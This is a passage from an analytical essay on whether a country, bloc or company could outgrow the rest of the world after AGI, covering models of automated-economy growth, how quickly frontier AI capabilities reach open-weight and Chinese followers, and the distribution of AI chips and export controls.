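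Davidson gives four reasons why a bloc might go ahead anyway. Its members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might share an ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, that no smaller group within the bloc could use to exclude the others. AI might let them make binding promises never to split. And if the winner is a single country, its government could stop any part of the economy from breaking away. Davidson finds the reasons based on shared ideology and a single government the most convincing.

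In a US-led alliance, the other members would have reason to worry that, after they helped the United States outgrow the rest of the world, it could be large enough to outgrow them too. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about half of the combined output of the United States, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. A shared belief in democracy would reassure the other members only if they expected that belief to last as long as the alliance did.

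A government may also fail to hold a country together. A commenter in the Forethought discussion points out that a government's power over its elites comes from the population. If automation left most people relatively poor while a few owners controlled the machines, the government might be unable to stop those owners from forming a smaller group of their own.

### Could a single company do it?

A company would avoid some of these problems because it is better coordinated. Forethought describes how one might outgrow the world in two steps. First, the company gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else does. It could protect the monopoly by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, since AI would do far more thinking than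 people do.

Second, it has to acquire more physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings, than the rest of the world combined before a rival catches up. Davidson puts the world's capital at $400 trillion, four times a world GDP of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy that much. He assumes, generously, that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to multiply it. Nine doublings would give $512 trillion, so its capital would have to double every month.

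Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, so he would bet against the company. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. The target has also risen since he wrote. Applying the same capital-to-GDP ratio to 2026 world GDP gives a capital stock of about $510 trillion, which nine doublings of $1 trillion would barely reach.

The company has to accumulate more capital than the rest of the world before its monopoly on AI ends, because firms improve their methods by producing, and those that produce more tend to improve faster. If the rest of the world obtained equally good AI while it still had more capital, it would build more machines in the next doubling and learn more. Its technology would then overtake the company's, and the company would fall further behind with each doubling.

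In the Forethought discussion, a commenter points out that growth needn't be so fast at the start. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings, an initial doubling time of 2.4 months is enough. Another notes that a company with plenty of skilled labour might need less than half of the world's capital. But even if that labour made each machine twice as productive, it would save only one doubling out of nine.

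Davidson also decided that he had started counting the company's lead too early. AI might first go through a software intelligence explosion, rapidly improving its own software. A rival's AI would become roughly as good only after that explosion ended, so the company would have better AI and more time to experiment with robots than he had assumed. In his revised scenario, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double monthly at first and then faster. Monthly doubling alone would give it $16 trillion of capital, about 4 percent of the world's $400 trillion. To pass $400 trillion, it would need to double its capital every 17 days on average.

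He still thinks a company is unlikely to reach a majority of world output, though he is less confident than before. It would need a secure monopoly, very fast physical growth and a government that didn't interfere, all at once. To keep the government from interfering, it would have to rely on lobbying and the courts. Sabotaging rivals might give it more time, but then it would not have won by growth alone.

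## How fast could an automated economy grow?

The value of a head start depends on how quickly the leader's output doubles. Estimates of that doubling time range from a few months to about 26 years. Most of the disagreement is about how much work would still need people, and for how long.

### Why labour limits growth

A haulage company with ten lorries and ten drivers gains little from an eleventh lorry, because nobody is free to drive it. A whole economy likewise gains little from adding machines without workers to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment and buildings. Long-run growth has come mainly from better technology and has been slow. American income per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, as the Stanford economist Chad Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic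 Future* (2026).

If factories could make robot workers as well as equipment, growth would depend on how quickly machines can build more machines and how much of their output the owners reinvest. This growth would not require new inventions. The incentive to invest would be strong, because a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks.

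### How long the machines would take to double

Binder uses input-output tables to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. These tables show how much of each input an industry uses, such as the ore, electricity and machining that go into aluminium. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. Binder takes the detailed American tables for 2017, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and leaves all other production methods unchanged.

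He then calculates the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can keep growing if it puts everything it makes back into production. It is the value of g at which the following equation balances, with every industry growing at the same pace:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A is the materials, energy and services that a unit of output uses up, D is the equipment that wears out, and K is the stock of plant that a unit of yearly output requires. The output left after the first two terms goes into new plant.

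With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − A − D)/K. Suppose making a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, leaving 40 cents for new plant. If a dollar of yearly output requires 60 cents' worth of plant, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 67 percent a year and doubles in about a year.

Binder's calculation for 402 industries gives a similar answer. The table shows how it changes with his assumptions.

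| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All output reinvested, no construction delays | About 1 year |
| Construction delays included | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear replace fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Existing technology, but methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |
| First doubling of electricity, starting from today's economy | About 4 years |

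The cost of robots makes little difference to growth, because they are a small part of what the machine economy has to build. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so poorer ores would not slow growth much either. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold.

The estimate of four to eight months assumes that firms drop methods that make sense only with human workers. Automated firms would not need offices or vehicles with driver's cabs. They would also prefer cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because in an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life. Binder discusses this preference in Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. Some old methods would become attractive again. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and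 less machinery per tonne than a modern one, which would be an advantage if workers were cheap to build. These gains are less certain than the basic estimate because calculating them means extrapolating from small changes in wages and equipment to very large ones.

The first doubling would be slower because today's economy makes many consumer goods and services but few robots or machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, production of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity production takes about four years to double because power plants require so much capital, then doubles again in two more years.

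These figures describe what is physically possible, and a real economy would probably grow more slowly. The transition model has a single planner directing investment across 71 industries, whereas real investors would hesitate and make mistakes. The calculation also leaves out trade, including any dependence on imported chipmaking machines. Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth, but he has not studied them in detail, and his industry categories may be too broad to reveal such a bottleneck.

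### From better-directed workers to tiny machines

Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time by rougher methods in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect physical growth to speed up in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and giving advice in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive. Another doubling would come from office workers moving into manual jobs. Together, these one-time gains would raise physical output about tenfold.

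That seems too high. Better instructions would not give a factory ten times as much electricity or steel, and in Binder's model, doubling electricity alone takes four years. In the American data he uses, plants at the 90th percentile also produce only about 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant.

In the second stage, robots build robot factories without human help. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. First, American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Running factories day and night under better management could cut that to a year or less. Second, a $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. Allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly, and for savings on human engineers and managers, brings this estimate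 to about a year too. Elsewhere, the essay gives a less definite figure of "a few years".

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the number of robots would grow 512-fold in a little over five years.

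The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures and double in days or weeks. The evidence for this comes from biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can copy themselves quickly, but unlike an economy, they don't have to build infrastructure such as power stations.

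### When AI speeds up AI research

Binder assumes that technology stays fixed, but AI could also speed up its own development by doing more of the research. As with economic growth, this feedback loop accelerates only if its effect outweighs diminishing returns.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this condition as a product of three quantities: how much algorithms improve with extra research effort, how much research effort grows as AI becomes more capable, and how much AI's capabilities grow as algorithms improve. If the product is greater than one, progress accelerates even without more researchers or chips. On their estimates, this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point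 has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and say that this figure has been rising. The 9 percent rests on rough reports of how much AI helps engineers, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The loop could also start and then stall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress slows if the set of research tasks only humans can do shrinks too slowly. Progress also slows if AI becomes more capable but not cheaper to run, because the number of automated researchers then stops growing. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast.

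The time needed to produce each new generation of AI is another constraint. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. Progress could be faster than exponential even if it doesn't.

Even a strong feedback loop in AI software might not produce fast economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy uses. A leading country or company could have superb automated AI researchers and still lack robots that can wire a building.

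### The case for slow growth

Many economists expect the tasks that are hardest to automate to hold back everything else. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". In their model, every task is essential, so an unlimited supply of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others.

Suppose that machines can suddenly do a group of tasks without limit, and that nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

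(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means not very easily. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy less than 1 percent larger. Unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would add just under a fifth.

They then simulate two scenarios. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be without the acceleration. If machines in every industry instead improve as fast as computers have, growth becomes explosive, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this faster scenario reaches 13 percent a year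 by 2040, a rate that would double output in just under six years.

The historical evidence behind the model is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks machines took over each year, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". Their main estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

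Other forecasts are lower still. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7 points. Even with the higher figure added to 2 percent growth, the economy would take 26 years to double. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post on Jones's work, gives a similar forecast that the effect on total growth will look modest for years.

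Binder objects that forecasts like Acemoglu's essentially assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. That is a fair objection to using them as evidence about full automation, which they don't model. The objection doesn't apply to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, which expects an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress but still rejects the models that predict explosive economic growth.

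### Could freed workers do the remaining tasks?

In reply to the weak-links argument, Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one. Production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, and by that time AI could probably do the remaining tasks too.

Binder's reply is consistent with weak links as long as workers can move to the tasks that remain. The formula from Jones and Tonetti seems to contradict the reply, because with σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of 95 percent of the economy multiplies output by only 3.6. But the formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed. If only one worker in twenty did those tasks before, and everyone else could join them and work equally well, output would rise another twentyfold.

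The gain could be much smaller because the remaining tasks would be the hardest to automate, and many people might not be able to learn them. If only a quarter of the workforce could, production could grow fivefold rather than twentyfold. The gain also depends on whether the count of tasks includes those machines already do, which Jones and Tonetti estimate were 81 percent of all tasks in 2023. If 5 percent of all tasks stayed human, that would be about a quarter of what people do now, and freed workers could expand that work only about fourfold.

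To go from a quarter of world output to half, a leader would have to grow threefold relative to everyone else. It could do so even if a third of today's work still required people, provided that all the workers freed by automation could move into that work. Reaching 90 percent would require 27-fold relative growth, but moving freed workers into the remaining work would allow only 20-fold growth even if just one task in twenty still required people. Weak links, the tasks that still need people, are therefore a stronger argument against overwhelming dominance than against a narrow majority.

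They also affect when fast growth could begin. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that nearly all of the disagreement with Jones is about when robots will match people at general physical work. Its author expects this around 2030 and thinks growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The author reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later. Some of the tasks that Jones expects people to keep, such as caring for dementia patients or playing professional sport, would not hold back factories, though rewiring buildings might. GDP would still include human services, which is partly why Jones's growth rates are so much lower than Binder's estimates of physical output.

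### Robots and productivity so far

Robot production is growing much more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. Epoch AI finds that it doubles about every three years. One limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement at a robot's joints. According to Forethought, fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots had been built by 2025, and the number of robots of all kinds took six years to double.

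Past robot production is a weak guide to production after AGI, because today's robots can do only a few jobs and few firms want them. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Epoch AI thinks factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. That is roughly consistent with Binder's model, in which the robot population passes 20 million about four years after full automation begins.

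AI's measured effect on the economy is also small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, or less than 0.3 percent a year. The survey doesn't contradict Binder, whose growth rates apply only once machines can do nearly everything, but it does show how far AI's abilities can advance before output responds.

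### When one or two years would matter

If output elsewhere did not grow, a leader that starts with a quarter of world output would need a doubling time of less than eight months to reach half during a one-year head start, or up to 15 months during a two-year head start. The American share is smaller when measured at purchasing power parity (PPP), so the United States would need a doubling time of less than five months with a one-year head start and just over nine months with a two-year head start.

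If output doubles in about a year, as in Binder's basic estimate, a two-year head start would therefore be enough for a majority of world output at market exchange rates, but a one-year head start would not, and the United States would still fall short at purchasing power parity (PPP). If output doubles in four to eight months, his other estimate, even a one-year head start would be enough at market rates. Growth of 13 percent a year, as in Jones's faster scenario, would raise the leader's share only from 25 to 30 percent in two years.

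The slow first doubling would also delay the effect of a head start. Suppose the rest of the world follows Binder's path two years behind the leader, and that electricity is a fair guide to total output. When the followers begin, the leader has not yet doubled its output. Four years later, the leader produces four times as much as it did at the start, the followers produce twice as much, and the leader has 40 percent of the world total. Its share passes half later, as its doubling time falls towards a year. The followers would therefore have at least four years after starting their own build-out to shorten their two-year lag before the leader gained a majority.

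## How quickly do frontier AI capabilities reach followers?

The best AI models that anyone can download are three to seven months behind the best that companies sell. If AGI spread as fast, a leader's head start would be much shorter than the 19 months the leader would need to go from a quarter of world output to half, with its output doubling every year. But AGI might spread differently, because AI would be doing much of the research by then.

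A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and customers pay to send it requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. The best open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese, so the gap between closed and open models is also a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

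### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, open-weight models trailed even OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On an average of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9. The gap then narrowed, and by December 2024 DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored within two points of GPT-4o, which had come out that May.

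Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the same index to the date the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind. DeepSeek-R1, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026.

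The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Moonshot's own lag was shorter, because it began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 52 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model that Kimi matched.

Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its Capabilities Index. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the method to hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The table includes GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

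| Follower | Ability tested | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | General | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General | Up to October 2025 | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
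| Open-weight models | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Followers have kept pace with a fast-moving leader. GPT-4 scored 126 on Epoch AI's index in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Over that time, the general lag has mostly stayed within a few months of its current length.

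### Why the real gap may be larger

*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model towards tests whose questions are public, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how useful a model would be in a factory or laboratory, where the tasks are also new to it.

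The gap also seems larger on long tasks. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking problems and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short problems, but only a model released almost seven months earlier on the long attack. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of long attacks. If the result holds up, it matters for automation because most jobs are more like the long attack than the short problems.

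All these comparisons start from when a closed model became available, but its developer may have had it for much longer. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add four months to any lag measured against o3. A company trying to outgrow the world would have even more reason to keep its best model private.

Followers may be ahead on cost. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older, on problems that both always solved. At advertised prices, each problem cost $0.28 with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude. AGI in Binder's sense has to be cheap as well as capable, so a follower with a slightly worse but much cheaper model could automate some work first.

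### How capabilities spread

Rivals can sometimes reproduce a capability knowing little more than that it is possible. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a chart showing that the model's scores rose when it spent more computing power on each answer. Forethought argues that this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Several other laboratories released reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay also describes how a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

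Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, which helps leaders as well as followers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer a lot of ability, but less to small models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition test. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Epoch AI roughly guesses that distillation lets a laboratory match a rival's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably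 not ten times less. The follower would still need to train its own model by trial and error for it to reason well in many settings.

Stealing the weights would be faster than any of these, because the thief would get a working model without training one. But weights don't include the methods and experiments behind them, so the thief might still be unable to build the next model.

Epoch AI points out that even a laboratory that learned a rival's method instantly would have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead. The entire general lag Raschka measures is also about three months, so copying is already fast. However, Epoch AI doubts that followers with a tenth of the leader's computing power could fully make up for the difference.

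### Attempts to stop the spread

Open weights are available only if companies choose to publish them, and companies can change their policies. After DeepSeek-R1's success, the Chinese company Baidu started publishing weights that it had previously kept closed. Alibaba has recently moved toward keeping its weights closed, and Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the release of its largest Llama 4 model. A follower that relies on other companies' open models could therefore lose access to new ones just as AI became most valuable.

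American companies have tried to prevent distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that the American companies want the government to regulate distillation. These accusations come from competitors, but they suggest that a company can't easily sell a model to millions of customers while keeping it from a determined rival.

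Restricting who can use a model is more effective, at least for a while. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind.

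The US government went further on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and reports that the government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

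The government then let a group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 had been unavailable for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

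The controls were meant to prevent misuse, not to gain an economic lead, and they were too brief to show what a lasting ban would do. They did show that a government can cut off foreign access to a model overnight, but American customers lost access too. A lasting ban would need a better way to check who was using a model, and it would not affect models that Chinese companies developed themselves.

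### Would copying keep up with automated research?

Davidson expects technology to spread widely after AGI unless a government makes a large effort to prevent it. Rivals could train on the outputs of any AI that the leader sold, and could buy and take apart its robots. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad. For example, their AI might teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. To keep that knowledge at home, the US government would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Davidson says this is the part of his argument he is least sure about.

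Kokotajlo disagrees, partly because he expects copying to stay at human speed however fast the leader advances. Foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and start making their own, and by then the product would be obsolete.

Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks. Today many employees know a laboratory's important secrets, and any of them could talk, change jobs or spy. If AI did all the research, perhaps no human would know those secrets. He thinks a company could more easily prevent leaks by its AI systems than by an industry full of people. The leader's AI would also make its computers harder to hack.

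Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would become less effective, but thinks they matter less than sales and publications. He also asks why copying would speed up less than invention. Someone copying a product starts with clues, so AI that can design it from scratch should be able to copy it at least as quickly. Kokotajlo accepts this if both sides have similar AI. He had been imagining a leader with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and followers with nothing close to it.

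The answer depends on which AI the followers can use. Davidson thinks competition would help them. If several American companies had equally good AI, each would want to sell its AI to German manufacturers, even if those manufacturers used it to copy American products. A company that had a monopoly on the AI and also made the products would have good reason to refuse to sell it.

If Germany couldn't use American AI, it might turn to Chinese AI that was six months behind. Davidson concedes that six months could be too far behind if AI software improved as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped to write. He estimates that a six-month lead would then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. But he thinks followers could still catch up once software progress slowed, if the industrial boom had years left to run. Kokotajlo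 thinks the leader could already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity by then.

Evidence from 2026 can't settle this, because no laboratory yet does research ten or a hundred times faster than its rivals. The measured lags support Davidson's view that technology spreads quickly as long as companies sell their best models. But Epoch AI expects leaders to gain a growing research advantage, because they can run more copies of the best AI to improve their own systems. In April 2026 it judged this effect perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing".

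### What a three-month lag would be worth

If the leader's research ran ten times faster than it does today, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Two and a half years before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, OpenAI was about to release GPT-4o. A later version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch AI's index, 45 points below Fable 5.2.

Faster copying would shorten the lag. The table starts from today's three-month lag and shows how much progress a follower would be missing, measured at today's pace.

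| Speed of the leader's research | Copying at today's speed | Copying three times faster | Copying sped up as much as research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.5 years | 10 months | 3 months |
| 30 times today's | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 100 times today's | 25 years | 8 years | 3 months |

Kokotajlo's view corresponds roughly to the first column of results and Davidson's to the last. The first column may understate how well followers would do if research depends on training new models. To make years of progress in three months, the leader would have to train each model much faster than it does today, and followers could do the same once they learned how.

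Even a lead equal to 25 years of progress would not by itself give the leader a majority of world output. If output doubles every year and followers are on the same growth path three months behind, a leader that starts with 25 percent of world output rises only to 28 percent. A seven-month lag would raise its share to 33 percent. For the leader to reach half with a three-month lag, its output would have to double about every eight weeks. With a seven-month lag, doubling every four and a half months would be almost enough, and that pace is near the fast end of Binder's estimates.

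A majority of world output is much more likely if followers take years to copy the leader's robots and factories. Kokotajlo expects them to take that long if they lack good AI. The lags measured so far provide little evidence of how long copying would take, because they are lags between AI models, not between the machines those models might design.

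## Can followers deploy the AI they obtain?

A follower that has copied a model's weights still needs chips, data centres, fast networks and electricity to run the model. Physical work also takes robots and factories, and firms have to reorganise around what the AI can do. A country that lacks any of these could have the same AI as the leader and still grow much more slowly.

### Who has the chips

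Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The writer Dan Wang also gives a ratio of about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one.

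Parrack argues that this advantage extends beyond research, because a country with more chips can run more AI workers across its economy. AI computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose, for illustration, that each could do the work of five people. China's chips could then do the work of 10 million people, between 1 and 2 percent of its workforce. The United States, running the same model on seven times as many chips, could do the work of 70 million people, about two-fifths of its workforce.

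Part of the gap comes from money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while the Chinese company Alibaba plans to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years. Chinese companies also have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

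China has a greater shortage of chips than of data centres to put them in. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China. That gives China over 40 percent as much data-centre capacity as the United States, but it has only about 14 percent as much AI computing capacity. The comparison is rough because many data centres do non-AI work, such as storing files. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have only about 14 gigawatts, so European followers might have to build data centres as well as buy chips.

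### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

The other main reason for the gap is American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In 2025 the US government tightened the controls on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, and Nvidia's official exports to China paused. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer, had overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power.

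By October 2025 the US government was approving H20 exports only in limited quantities and was reportedly considering whether to allow the B30A, a chip more than 12 times as powerful, according to the think tank IFP (2025). In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, whose performance is almost ten times the export-control threshold. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

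*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even where sales were licensed. A buyer might reasonably prefer a worse chip to one whose supply the US government could cut off again.

Epoch AI estimates that, despite export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing capacity. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

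Controls on chip shipments also don't stop a company from using them in another country over the internet. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

### Could Huawei close the gap?

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated Horinger's capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. They think it runs about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Each of Horinger's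 main chips has less than a third of the performance of Nvidia's B200 or B300.

Horinger is also growing slowly for an industrial explosion. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, which implies a doubling time of almost two years.

Z.ai has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). At full power it would be several times the size of Horinger. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so much of Z.ai's capacity may not be in use yet.

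*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The gap could widen after that, mainly because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 100 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

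Chinese AI companies are nonetheless moving to Huawei's chips. According to Hart, DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of them at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported.

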